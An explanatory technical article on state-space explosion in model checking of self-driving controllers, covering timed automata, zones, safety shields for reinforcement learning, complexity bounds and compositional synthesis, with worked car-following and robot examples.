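# State-space explosion in model checking of driving systems, and how splitting the problem or separating sensing from decision periods can reduce it

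## Checking every state: models, safety properties and shields

Model checking is an algorithmic way to check whether a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every state the model can reach. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field, and engineers apply it most often to hardware designs. Researchers have since extended it to systems in which timing matters, such as cars that steer and brake themselves. The main obstacle is state-space explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as a model gains vehicles, finer measurements or further decisions. A designer can reduce it by splitting the problem among vehicles, requirements or stretches of road, or by letting the vehicle sense its surroundings more often than it chooses a new action.

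### States, runs and safety properties

A common example has one car following another in the same lane. In an early version, Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control*, the rear car has a distance sensor and needs a controller that puts safety before good progress. The numbers here come from *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), which chains such pairs into a ten-car platoon.

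Three variables describe the pair: the speed v of the rear car, the speed w of the front car and the gap d between them. Both speeds lie between −10 and 20 m/s, where a negative speed means reversing. The rear car's controller has a decision period of one second, so each second it chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² and holds it until the next choice. The front car picks from the same three values, and the controller cannot influence its choice. The gap must stay above 0 m so that the cars don't crash, and below 200 m so that the controller can't avoid crashes by never setting off.

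A state fixes the value of every variable, so v = 10, w = 10, d = 20 is one state. A transition is a step from one state to the next under some action. Over one second the gap changes by (w − v) + (a_w − a_v)/2, where a_w and a_v are the two accelerations. If the rear car holds its speed and the front car brakes, the next state is v = 10, w = 8, d = 19. A run is a sequence of states and actions in which every step is a transition. A safety property is a set φ of states, and a run is safe if it never leaves φ. Here φ contains the states with 0 < d < 200.

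In the platoon model, the front car's acceleration is random, and above 10 m/s the car is twice as likely to brake as to hold its speed. The safety check ignores these probabilities. It counts any step with a probability above zero as a transition that the controller must handle safely.

A road test or a simulation examines one run at a time. In each second the two cars have up to nine combinations of accelerations, so a 100-second drive can unfold in as many as 9^100 ways, roughly 10^95. Any test programme samples only a tiny fraction of them. Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024), whose *CommonUppRoad* framework connects a library of driving scenarios to a model checker, note that companies drive millions of test miles a year and accidents still occur.

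Model checking avoids examining every run by searching the model's states. All runs that reach the same state have the same possible futures, so the algorithm needs to examine each state only once. If the search finishes without reaching a state outside φ, every run of the model is safe, however long it lasts. If it reaches one, the path to that state is an unsafe run that an engineer can study.

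### Clocks, zones and timed games

The two-car model moves in steps of one second. Other control problems need finer timing, for instance a brake that responds between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds after the command. The standard model for them is the timed automaton, a finite graph of locations with a finite set of clocks that all advance at the same rate. An edge may carry a guard, which is a condition on the clocks such as x ≥ 2 that must hold for the automaton to take the edge, and a reset, which sets some clocks back to 0. A state is now a location plus a value for every clock, and there are infinitely many states because clock values are real numbers.

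*Zone-based verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022) surveys how tools check timed automata despite their infinitely many states. The tools group clock values into zones, where a zone is the set of all clock values that satisfy a list of bounds on clocks and on differences between clocks, for example x₁ ≥ 3, x₂ ≤ 5 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 4. To follow an edge, the tool cuts the zone down to the values that satisfy the guard, applies the resets, and then adds every value that the clocks can reach as time passes. The result is another zone. For n clocks, the tool stores a zone as a table of (n + 1)² bounds, which can represent infinitely many states.

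Zones alone do not make the search finite. Take a clock x that resets whenever it reaches 1 and a clock y that never resets. After k resets, y is k ahead of x, so every further second produces a new zone. If no guard compares y with a number larger than 3, however, all values of y above 3 are interchangeable, and once k exceeds 3 the tool can replace y − x = k by y − x > 3. This widening, called extrapolation, leaves only finitely many zones, and the model checker UPPAAL relies on it. Bouyer and colleagues state that if guards compare only single clocks with constants, the search ends and reports a location as reachable exactly when it is. If guards also compare the difference of two clocks with a constant, the method can wrongly report a location as reachable.

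A timed game divides the edges of a timed automaton between a controller, which has the controllable edges, and its environment, meaning everything else in the model, which has the uncontrollable ones. For the rear car, its own acceleration is controllable and the front car's is not. In each round, the controller proposes a delay and an action, and the environment either lets the proposal happen or takes one of its own edges at any moment up to the end of that delay (Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*). UPPAAL-Tiga, the version of UPPAAL for such games, also gives the environment priority over the controller (Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues, 2007, *UPPAAL-Tiga*).

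In a game, a strategy is a rule that gives the controller's allowed actions in each state. The problem is to determine whether some strategy keeps every resulting run safe. Cassez and colleagues illustrate this with a juggler who keeps two plates spinning while a mosquito lands on them. Each landing reduces a plate's stability by one second. If the mosquito stays away for at least two seconds after each landing, the tool finds a strategy that keeps both plates up forever. If it can return after one second, no such strategy exists.

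### Computing a shield backwards

A shield is a strategy that allows only actions after which the controller can still guarantee safety. It is not enough to forbid actions that cause a crash within the next second, because a car may already be too fast to stop. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the crash. Let B₀ be the set of states outside φ. Each round enlarges the bad set:

Bᵢ₊₁ = Bᵢ ∪ { s : for every action a, some transition from s under a leads into Bᵢ }

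Each round adds to the bad set any state where every action has some transition into the set. The rule considers every action because the controller picks the action and would take a safe one if there were any. One bad transition is enough to rule out an action because the environment determines which transition occurs, and the controller must be ready for the worst. The computation stops when a round adds nothing, which must happen in a finite model because each earlier round added at least one state. In every state outside the final bad set B, the shield allows exactly those actions whose transitions all stay outside B.

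Cassez and colleagues run the same computation but start with all the states in φ and remove states until the set stops changing. The result is the most permissive shield, which Brorholt and colleagues define as the one that allows the largest set of actions in each state. It is unique because it equals the union of all shields for φ.

This can be done by hand for a small version of the car example. The front car drives at 0 or 2 m/s and the rear car at 0, 2 or 4 m/s, the gap is a whole number of metres, and the 200 m limit no longer applies. The accelerations and the one-second decision period stay the same, except that neither car can leave its range of speeds. In one second, a car that brakes from 4 m/s covers 3 m, and one that brakes from 2 m/s covers 1 m. Each state is written as (rear speed, front speed, gap). The bad set starts with every state whose gap is 0 or less.

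Round 1 starts with (2, 0, 1). Even if the rear car brakes, it rolls 1 m and touches the front car if that car stays put, so this state joins the bad set. At 4 m/s behind a stationary car, the rear car travels 3 m while braking, so the states with gaps of 1, 2 and 3 m also join. If the front car is moving at 2 m/s, it covers at least 1 m even when it brakes, so for a rear car at 4 m/s only the states with gaps of 1 and 2 m join.

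In round 2, (4, 0, 4) joins the bad states because even if the rear car brakes, the next state is (2, 0, 1), which is already bad. From (4, 2, 3), if the rear car brakes and the front car holds its speed, the next state is (2, 2, 2), and from there the rear car can stop in time. If the front car brakes too, the next state is (2, 0, 1). The controller cannot rely on the front car holding its speed, so (4, 2, 3) also joins the bad states. Round 3 adds no states.

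Checking each action against the finished bad set then gives the shield. The table gives the smallest gap at which the shield allows each action. A dash marks an action that the speed range excludes.

| Rear speed, front speed (m/s) | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | – | 1 m | 3 m |
| 0, 2 | – | 1 m | 2 m |
| 2, 0 | 2 m | 4 m | 8 m |
| 2, 2 | 1 m | 3 m | 7 m |
| 4, 0 | 5 m | 9 m | – |
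| 4, 2 | 4 m | 8 m | – |

The rear car must brake if it is travelling at 4 m/s and is 6 m behind a stationary car, but at 9 m it may still choose whether to brake. The full example works the same way, except that the 200 m limit creates a second bad region, in which the front car is pulling away and the rear car can no longer catch up. The front car may also reverse, so the rear car sometimes has to reverse as well.

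Speeds and gaps are continuous but, unlike clocks, do not advance at a fixed rate, so zones do not cover them. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, instead lay a grid over the state space and treat each cell as one state. A cell has a transition to another if some point in the first can reach some point in the second within one decision period. If these transitions are exact, a shield for the grid is also a shield for the continuous model. But for general dynamics, no algorithm can always decide which cells are reachable, so Brorholt and colleagues simulate from regularly spaced points in each cell and record where the simulations end.

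That procedure can miss a transition, so there is statistical evidence, but no proof, that the resulting shield is safe. They tested it with a driver that picks actions at random, because a trained driver might avoid unsafe actions even without the shield. On a two-car cruise-control model they found no unsafe run and estimated, with 99% confidence, that the probability of a safe run is at least 99.9995%. The grid also has to be fine enough. With cells of side 1 and two sample points per dimension, the algorithm classed even the starting state as unsafe, and a usable shield needed cells of side 0.5, about eight times as many. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the method into UPPAAL and lets the user choose the number of sample points and repeated simulations.

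### A shield around a learning driver

The shield in the table leaves many choices open, and reinforcement learning is one way to make them. A program tries actions, receives a reward or penalty after each, and adjusts its policy to do better on average, but this gives no guarantee for the worst case. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield either before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner removes unsafe actions from the list ahead of each choice. If the shield comes after the learner, it checks the chosen action and substitutes a safe one when that action is unsafe.

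Placing the shield behind the learner also works for a policy that has finished training, and the learner need not know the shield exists. During training, however, the designer must decide what reward to give a rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a penalty, or the reward that the substitute action earned. Under either rule, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

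Performance depends heavily on whether the shield is applied during training or only afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues trained cruise-control policies for 12,000 episodes. Policies trained under the shield from the start reached an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 when the shield was added after training. In the second case the shield intervened an average of 13.5 times per run, and tuning which safe action it substituted lowered the cost only to 10,768. Their explanation is that a policy trained without a shield may settle on behaviour that the shield later forbids, so each correction takes the car somewhere the policy did not plan for. They also tried replacing the shield with a penalty for each violation during training. Larger penalties reduced the violations but did not guarantee safety.

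Gu and colleagues follow the same order for a car in road scenarios such as a left turn at an intersection. They first use UPPAAL to search for a permissive controller that keeps the car from colliding or leaving the road, then use reinforcement learning to look for a fast route to the goal among the actions the controller allows.

### From the model to the road

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins the game as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. This rule is sensible for computing a shield, since no controller can prepare for everything, but it means that the guarantee ends at that moment.

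In the small example, the table allows the rear car to brake in state (4, 2, 4), which is safe in the model. But if the front car hits an obstacle and stops instantly, the rear car covers 3 m while braking and ends up 1 m behind it, still moving at 2 m/s. One second later the gap is 0. The full example has the same weakness, because its front car never brakes harder than 2 m/s², while a real car in an emergency brakes several times harder.

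In the model, the controller also gets exact readings and responds immediately. Suppose a car approaches a stationary car at 4 m/s, and its sensor reports a gap of 5 m when the true gap is 4 m. The approaching car is already in the bad set, but the table still lists braking as safe. Omitting a variable can cause similar errors. In the 2025 tool of Brorholt and colleagues, an omitted variable keeps its initial value throughout the computation, which is harmless for a cost counter. But if road grip were omitted and its initial value were dry asphalt, the tool would compute a shield for dry asphalt only.

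## How the state space of a driving model grows

The number of possible states in a model is the number of combinations of values its variables can take, so each new variable multiplies the total. In a driving model, the total grows with more vehicles, finer measurements, more clocks, a longer horizon and more freedom for other drivers.

### Vehicles

In the car-following model of Brorholt and colleagues, a car either keeps its speed or changes it by 2 m/s each second, so a car that starts at an even speed has 16 possible speeds between −10 and 20 m/s. When all speeds are even, the gap between two cars changes by whole metres, and the safe gaps run from 1 to 199 m. Two cars therefore have 16² × 199 safe combinations of speeds and gap, and n cars have 16ⁿ × 199ⁿ⁻¹.

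| Cars | Calculation | States | Joint actions of the controlled cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16² × 199 | 50,944 | 3 |
| 3 | 16³ × 199² | about 162 million | 9 |
| 4 | 16⁴ × 199³ | about 5 × 10¹¹ | 27 |
| 10 | 16¹⁰ × 199⁹ | about 5 × 10³² | 19,683 |

These numbers are calculated from the published parameters, not counted by the tool. They leave out states where a gap has reached 0 or 200 m, since the algorithm can treat them all as one bad state.

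Each additional car multiplies the number of states by 16 × 199 = 3,184. At a billion states per second, a computer would go through the three-car states in a fraction of a second, but the ten-car states would take more than 10¹⁶ years. Computing a shield is far slower, because the algorithm must check every joint action against every move of the front car. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a single shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete.

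Researchers often shrink the ranges to keep such experiments feasible. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the same platoon, but its default experiment has three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 m/s and gaps below 20 m. If the cars start at even speeds, there are 2³ × 19² = 2,888 safe combinations of speeds and gaps, not counting the variables that record damage, rule violations and elapsed steps.

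### Resolution

Suppose the cars could also brake or accelerate at 1 m/s². Speeds would then take 31 values, and gaps would change in steps of half a metre, giving 399 safe values. The two-car model would have 31² × 399 = 383,439 states, about 7.5 times as many as before. The ten-car model would grow by a factor of about 390,000, because every car and every gap needs the finer scale.

The states of most physical models don't stay on a grid so neatly, and the designer has to choose the size of the cells. Halving the side of a cell in k variables multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ. For example, the three-variable cruise-control grid in the 2023 paper by Brorholt and colleagues had about 190,000 cells at first and 1.5 million at the usable size. In the same paper's two-variable model, a controller must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. Halving the side of the cells in that model quadrupled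 their number to 3.6 million and increased the time to compute a shield more than eightfold, from 2 minutes 14 seconds to 19 minutes.

The state space also grows with the number of decimal places stored. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, stores a car's two coordinates, speed, acceleration and heading as whole numbers that stand for decimals. One more decimal place gives each variable ten times as many values, so the five together can have up to 100,000 times as many combinations.

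### Clocks

Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced timed automata, explained how clocks add states in *A Theory of Timed Automata* (1994). They grouped combinations of clock values into regions, so that any two combinations in the same region satisfy the same guards now and can satisfy the same sequences of guards later. If a model has n clocks and compares each clock with whole numbers up to c, there are at most n! × 2ⁿ × (2c + 2)ⁿ regions. The factor n! arises because a region records the order in which the clocks will next reach a whole number.

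With c = 10, this limit is 44 regions for one clock, 3,872 for two, 511,104 for three and about 90 million for four. Switching the time unit from seconds to milliseconds raises c from 10 to 10,000 and multiplies the limit for four clocks by about 7 × 10¹¹. A model usually has far fewer zones than the region limit, since one zone can cover many regions, but the number of zones can still grow exponentially.

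CommonUppRoad, the framework of Gu and colleagues, limits this growth by using a single clock to time the actions of all vehicles. It also stores the road network, the stationary obstacles and the goal as constants, which add nothing to the state space because they never change during a run. The tool still takes time to check the car's position against them.

### Horizon

The horizon is the length of time a model covers before it stops or resets. In the car-following model, a longer horizon adds no states, because a state doesn't record the time and the shield works for drives of any length. If a state also recorded the elapsed seconds, the number of states would grow only in proportion to the horizon.

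The state space can still grow exponentially when a longer horizon lets the vehicle reach new states. Two runs share a state only if they agree on every variable. A car that steers and accelerates in two dimensions rarely reaches the same position, heading and speed through two different sequences of actions, so almost every sequence can lead to its own state. With three actions per step, there are 59,049 sequences after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty. A longer decision period would leave fewer choices within the same horizon.

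Path explosion is a separate problem, in which the number of runs grows exponentially whether or not the number of states does. It affects methods that follow runs one at a time, such as symbolic execution, a testing technique that works out which inputs lead down each path of a program. With nine combinations of accelerations each second, the two-car model can have 59,049 runs after five seconds, more than its 50,944 safe states. A model checker avoids this by examining each state only once, but that helps little with the steering car, because its runs seldom reach the same state.

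### The environment's freedom to react

If the front car always drove at one known speed, the controller would need to track only its own speed and the gap, which have 16 × 199 = 3,184 safe combinations. If the front car can choose its acceleration, the state must also include the front car's speed, which makes the number 16 times larger. Each action of the rear car then has up to three possible outcomes instead of one.

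If the front car follows a recorded trajectory, it has no choices, but its speed depends on the time, so the state must include the time instead of that speed. For a 100-second drive, that gives up to 318,400 combinations, more than in the model with a free front car, although many of them would be unreachable. CommonRoad, the scenario library behind CommonUppRoad, offers both recorded trajectories and vehicles whose behaviour is unknown. It describes this behaviour either by the areas a vehicle may occupy or by probabilities.

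Letting other drivers choose how to react also turns the tool's task into solving a game, because a single safe run is a usable plan only when the surroundings are predictable.

### Measurements on road scenarios

Gu and colleagues tested how well UPPAAL could handle such models in two experiments. For the first, they picked ten CommonRoad scenarios, ranging from simple to complex, and converted each into a timed game. They set the horizon to ten time units and started the car close enough to its goal to arrive in time. They then used UPPAAL on a laptop with 16 GB of memory to find one safe run, compute a shield, and learn a route to the goal under that shield.

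All thirty queries succeeded, each in under 30 seconds. The slowest, the shield for the first scenario, took 28.9 seconds, and that scenario's three queries took about 57 seconds in total. The shields for the other nine scenarios took between 0.05 and 14.4 seconds. Gu and colleagues attribute the slow case to two moving vehicles near the car, whereas in the other scenarios the moving vehicles were far away as the car approached its goal. All ten models had the same horizon, so it can't explain why the slowest shield took more than 500 times as long as the fastest.

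In six of the scenarios, computing the shield took between 9 and 79 times as long as finding one safe run. The search for a safe run can stop as soon as it finds one, but a shield must include every safe action in every state it covers. In the other four scenarios, computing the shield took less than half as long as finding one safe run.

In their second experiment, Gu and colleagues increased the horizon and the distance to the goal together in one scenario. As the horizon grew linearly, the time to compute the shield grew exponentially. The time to learn under the finished shield grew linearly, as expected if each training episode is a simulation whose length is proportional to the horizon. But this learning can't start until the shield is ready, so the combined method still takes exponential time. The experiment covers only one scenario and doesn't separate the effect of the horizon from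 that of the distance.

### Learning first and checking afterwards

The time needed to learn without a shield also rose linearly, but this method gives up the guarantee because it covers only the runs it simulates. If a policy crashes only when other drivers do something that happens in one run in a million, 12,000 training episodes would have an almost 99% chance of missing that behaviour, and the policy would look safe.

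Gu compares exhaustive search with learning in terms of soundness and completeness. Exhaustive search is sound, because any strategy it returns is safe, and complete, because it finds a safe strategy whenever the model has one. Learning has neither property, so it may return an unsafe strategy or fail to find a safe one that exists.

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an unsafe run from a finite sample, so more simulation reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) presents it as a way around state-space explosion that gives probabilistic guarantees with confidence intervals. One such guarantee is the estimate that the cruise-control shield of Brorholt and colleagues keeps at least 99.9995% of runs safe. At that rate, a fleet that makes a million trips a day could still have five crashes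 a day.

Gu and colleagues restore the guarantee by running the model checker on the learned strategy. One query checks that the car never collides or leaves the road, and another checks that it always reaches the goal, whatever the other vehicles do. Verifying a fixed strategy is usually easier than computing a shield because the search follows only the action that the strategy picks in each state, though it must still follow every reaction of the other vehicles.

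If either check fails, Gu and colleagues increase the number of training episodes and learn again. The total time includes every round of learning and checking, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds it will take. Their linear curve for learning without a shield shows only the final round, whose result passed both checks. They say the whole process can take longer than the exhaustive search when the failed rounds are included. They still recommend learning when the state space is too large to search, although the check afterwards also has to fit into memory.

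In his dissertation, *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Gu (2022) makes a similar trade for teams of autonomous machines, such as those in a quarry. He found that graph search didn't scale to large numbers of machines and that a learning-based planner could handle more. He classes this planner as sound, unlike learning on its own, but not complete, so it can miss a plan that exists.

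Gu, Moezkarimi and Sirjani, in *Guess and then Check*, mix the two kinds of search more closely. In their example, two robots deliver goods on a grid of 7 × 4 cells and may slip on wet floors into the cell below their target. The algorithm first explores all the robots' actions but, in each state, only the environment reaction that a learning algorithm rates as most harmful. It uses the result to guess a controller. It then explores only that controller's actions, but against every reaction. If it reaches a state the controller doesn't cover, it guesses again from there. A final phase checks that an observer can't infer confidential information, such as the order of the robots' tasks, from their movements.

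In an idealised case with three actions and three reactions per step, and runs that never meet, ten steps give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, runs. The guess would follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them, and the check would follow the same number if the first guess is right. The evidence so far is preliminary. Gu and colleagues used random simulation instead of learning for the guess and repeated the experiment ten times on several versions of the robot example. They found that guessing and checking for safety each explored far fewer states than the model has, but they did not report running times.

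### Undecidable models

State-space explosion occurs when a model has finitely many states or zones, but too many to check with the available time and memory. For some other models, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however much memory it has. Most questions about software with unbounded integers or recursion are undecidable in this sense, and so is reachability for hybrid automata in general. A hybrid automaton combines discrete steps with variables that follow differential equations, which makes it a natural way to model a car with realistic steering and braking.

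Tools avoid undecidability by changing the model. UPPAAL allows differential equations for hybrid clocks but doesn't allow those clocks in guards, so the exhaustive search can ignore them. Gu's dissertation replaces a hybrid model with a discrete-time model that allows all the behaviour of the original and possibly more. If the replacement is safe, so is the original, but the replacement may contain a crash that the original doesn't.

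Brorholt and colleagues tested such a conservative method on their bouncing-ball model using JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set certain to contain all the states a system can reach. With a time step of 0.002, it ran for more than 24 hours and then classed the starting state as unsafe. With a step of 0.001, it took 41 hours to produce a shield that is safe by construction. Their own sampling method took 19 minutes on the same grid, but it offers only statistical evidence of safety.

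### Complexity classes

Reachability for timed automata is decidable, but Alur and Dill proved that it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. A search through exponentially many states doesn't need exponential memory, because it can in principle keep only the current state and a step counter. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025) gives this argument for a system of k finite automata with total size n. The system can have about nᵏ combined states, but writing one down takes only about k log n bits. Practical tools still store the visited states to avoid exploring them repeatedly.

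Timed games are harder. They are EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm that solves all of them needs exponential time in the worst case. Thomas Henzinger and Peter Kopke proved the lower bound in *Discrete-Time Control for Rectangular Hybrid Automata* (1999), for controllers that observe and act only at whole-number times. Polynomial-time algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems have not been ruled out, but they would imply P = PSPACE, which few researchers expect.

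These results do not determine the exact exponent. Researchers used to derive such finer limits from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula, built from clauses of three terms, can take values that make it true. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Safety Verification* (Chini, Meyer and Saivasan, 2018) applied the hypothesis to programs whose threads share a memory, with a limit on how often the right to write passes between threads. For t threads with up to P states each, the hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than t log P. In effect, the number of threads had to stay in the exponent, as the number of vehicles does in the platoon.

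OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, with a formal proof in the proof checker Lean. Lower bounds that assumed ETH, including that of Chini and colleagues, or its stronger version, SETH, are therefore no longer supported. *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* (2024) cites one of the SETH bounds, under which no algorithm could do noticeably better than searching all nᵏ combined states of k automata with n states each. The PSPACE- and EXPTIME-hardness of timed automata and timed games does not depend on either hypothesis.

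The bounds could still be true without that support. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, a weaker assumption that the new algorithms don't contradict. Its examples are mostly problems about graphs and logical formulas, so each bound for program verification would need to be checked separately.

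The refutation won't make model checkers faster either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to beat exhaustive search.

### What general reduction techniques save

Symbolic encoding, partial-order reduction and abstraction can all delay the explosion. Symbolic encoding describes a set of states by a formula instead of listing them, as zones do for clocks. It also works well for the small car-following example, with speeds of at most 4 m/s and whole-metre gaps. Six thresholds, one for each of six pairs of speeds, describe the bad set there, however large the gaps become.

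A third car complicates the description. Suppose the rear car drives at 4 m/s, 3 m behind a middle car at 2 m/s, and the front car is stationary. If one controller directs both moving cars and the middle car has 4 m of room ahead, the middle car can hold its speed for a second while the rear car brakes, and then both can stop safely. If the middle car has only 3 m of room, it must brake at once, and the rear car hits it. Whether 3 m is a safe gap for the rear car therefore also depends on the gap ahead of the middle car. In a longer platoon, a car's safe gap can depend on several gaps ahead of it, and the formula can become nearly as large as the list it was meant to replace.

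Partial-order reduction saves work when the actions of different components don't affect one another, so their order doesn't matter. Ten vehicles on ten separate roads can each take one step in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Exploring one order, which has 11 states, is enough. In a platoon, however, each car's movement changes the gap its neighbour must respond to. The safety property also refers to those gaps, so the tool can't skip the intermediate states. In the model of Brorholt and colleagues, the cars all choose at the same moment, so there are no orders to remove.

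Abstraction merges states by discarding detail. If the small model dropped the front car's speed, it would have half as many states, but the controller would always have to assume that the front car might be stationary. At 4 m/s with a gap of 4 m, the model would then report a possible crash even when the front car is moving at 2 m/s and braking would be safe. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a paper on checking software, describes such false alarms as the usual drawback of a sound abstraction. It also says that pruning techniques can achieve dramatic reductions on systems with the right structure but don't fundamentally solve the problem of scale, and that symbolic techniques are brittle.

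Vehicles on a shared road have little of the independence that these techniques exploit, because any two may need the same space at the same time. In a platoon, though, the coupling is mostly local, since each gap changes only with the movements of two cars. Nine separate two-car problems have 9 × 50,944 = 458,496 states in total, compared with about 5 × 10³² for the joint problem. However, solving the two-car problems separately is safe only if the nine solutions work together.

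## Solving smaller problems and combining the strategies

A designer can divide a driving problem by requirement or by stretch of road. Dividing by requirement means solving a small game for each one, such as avoiding the car ahead or staying in lane. The vehicle then takes only actions that every resulting strategy allows. Dividing by stretch means cutting the journey into stages and running one strategy after another. Either way, the sizes of the small state spaces add instead of multiplying, but strategies that are correct separately can fail when combined.

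### Two shields with no common action

In the small car-following model from earlier, the rear car moves at 0, 2 or 4 m/s and the front car at 0 or 2 m/s. The table of smallest gaps gives the rear car's shield against collisions. If the rear car must also stay within 3 m of the front car because it is following a guide vehicle through fog, the same backward computation gives a shield for this requirement.

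When both cars are standing still 2 m apart, the collision shield allows the rear car only to stay put, because if it accelerated while the front car waited, the next state would be (2, 0, 1), which is already bad. The distance shield allows it only to accelerate. If it stayed put while the front car pulled away, the gap would be 3 m after one second, and even if the rear car then accelerated, the gap would be 4 m after two. Each shield correctly enforces its own requirement, but no action satisfies both.

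Ten states of this model are safe under each requirement taken alone, but in four of them the two shields allow no common action. Removing those four leaves six states. No action that both shields allow leads from these six to the removed four, so no more states need to be removed. When both cars are stationary, the rear car can meet both requirements from a gap of 1 m or 3 m but not from 2 m. With a limit of 4 m instead of 3 m, there is no conflict.

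In larger models, removing one state can eliminate the last action that both shields allow in another state, so that state must be removed too. Intersecting two shields is therefore only the first step of a new backward computation.

### Splitting by requirement

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2018), in *Compositional and symbolic synthesis of reactive controllers for multi-agent systems*, give an algorithm that tries to do most of this work in the small games. It applies to teams in which each agent's possible moves depend only on its own state. A car can brake whatever the others do, so vehicles fit this condition and affect one another only through the requirements. The overall requirement must be a list of smaller ones that all have to hold. The algorithm runs as follows:

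1. For each requirement, find the agents whose variables appear in it and build a game with only those agents.
2. Solve each game and keep its most permissive strategy.
3. Intersect the strategies. The team may take a joint action in a state if every small strategy allows its part of that action.
4. Go back to each small game and keep a pair of state and action only if the intersection allows it for at least one state of the missing agents.
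5. If no game has lost a pair, stop. Otherwise, delete the lost pairs and solve the games again.

Step 2 relies on the most permissive strategies. If each game's strategy allowed only one action, two strategies would often allow different actions, and their intersection would be empty even when the games had a winning action in common.

Alur and colleagues, for example, place three controlled robots and one uncontrolled robot on a grid. Each controlled robot must avoid the uncontrolled one, robot 1 must avoid robot 2, and robot 2 must avoid robot 3. These requirements give five two-robot games. On a 16 × 16 grid, each game has 256² = 65,536 combinations of positions, or 327,680 for all five. A single game with all four robots would have 256⁴, about 4.3 billion.

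The games must be solved again because the solution to one may depend on a move that the solution to another rules out. Suppose the game for robots 1 and 2 lets robot 1 advance because robot 2 can step aside, but the only free cell is a dead end where the uncontrolled robot could always trap robot 2. Solving the game for robot 2 and the uncontrolled robot rules out that step. Once step 4 has deleted the step from the game for robots 1 and 2, robot 1's advance leads to a collision, and that game must be solved again to remove the advance. Each round deletes at least one of finitely many pairs, so the algorithm always stops.

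Alur and colleagues also state that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning it returns a winning strategy exactly when one exists. The soundness claim has a gap, because Step 4 keeps an action if it fits *some* state of the missing agents, so it can miss a conflict that occurs only in particular combinations.

Shields computed for separate subproblems can conflict when combined. Suppose a car must not hit the car in front, and a lorry driving behind it at a constant 2 m/s must not hit it. When the car drives at 2 m/s, 2 m behind a stationary front car and 2 m ahead of the lorry, the shield for the front car allows only braking. The shield for the lorry forbids braking, because the lorry would reach the car two seconds later even if the car set off again at once. With 4 m of room ahead, both shields allow the car to hold its speed, but doing so puts it in this same state one second later.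 The combined problem has no safe state, because the front car may stay stationary forever and the lorry never stops.

Yet step 4 deletes no pairs here, because braking behind the front car is fine if the lorry is far back, and driving on ahead of the lorry is fine if the front car is far away. The algorithm stops after one round with a strategy that can reach a state with no allowed action. The published proof shows that runs that continue forever meet every requirement, but it doesn't rule out a run that gets stuck.

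An earlier algorithm by Filiot and colleagues includes a search of the combined game that would reveal such a dead end. Alur and colleagues left that search out because it often made their method slower than solving the whole problem at once. A designer who needs the guarantee should therefore check that every reachable combined state still has an action, which brings back part of the large state space.

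### What splitting saved in the robot experiments

Alur and colleagues ran their experiments on a square grid in which obstacles leave two narrow corridors. Uncontrolled robots move left and right along their own rows. The controlled robots must avoid collisions and, in some runs, also stay in line with one another or reach the bottom row within a set number of steps. The table compares central synthesis, which solves one game for all robots, with the split method on the same computer with 16 GB of memory.

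| Uncontrolled + controlled robots | Requirements | Grid | Central | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | no collisions | 64 × 64 | 0.07 s | 0.11 s |
| 1 + 2 | no collisions, reach the row | 16 × 16 | 14.9 min | 4.2 s |
| 1 + 2 | no collisions, reach the row | 32 × 32 | out of memory | 34.4 s |
| 1 + 3 | no collisions | 16 × 16 | 38.6 min | 3.0 min |
| 1 + 3 | all three | 8 × 8 | 88.9 min | 28.4 s |
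| 2 + 3 | no collisions, keep in line | 8 × 8 | 14.2 min | 8.0 min |
| 2 + 3 | all three | 8 × 8 | out of memory | 12.7 min |

With one robot of each kind there is little to split, and the extra bookkeeping makes the new method slightly slower. The gain ranges from less than a factor of two to more than 200. Alur and colleagues attribute this variation to coupling, since the small games come closer to the full one when each requirement involves more agents. Both methods used the variable ordering that suited central synthesis best, so the comparison isn't biased toward the new method.

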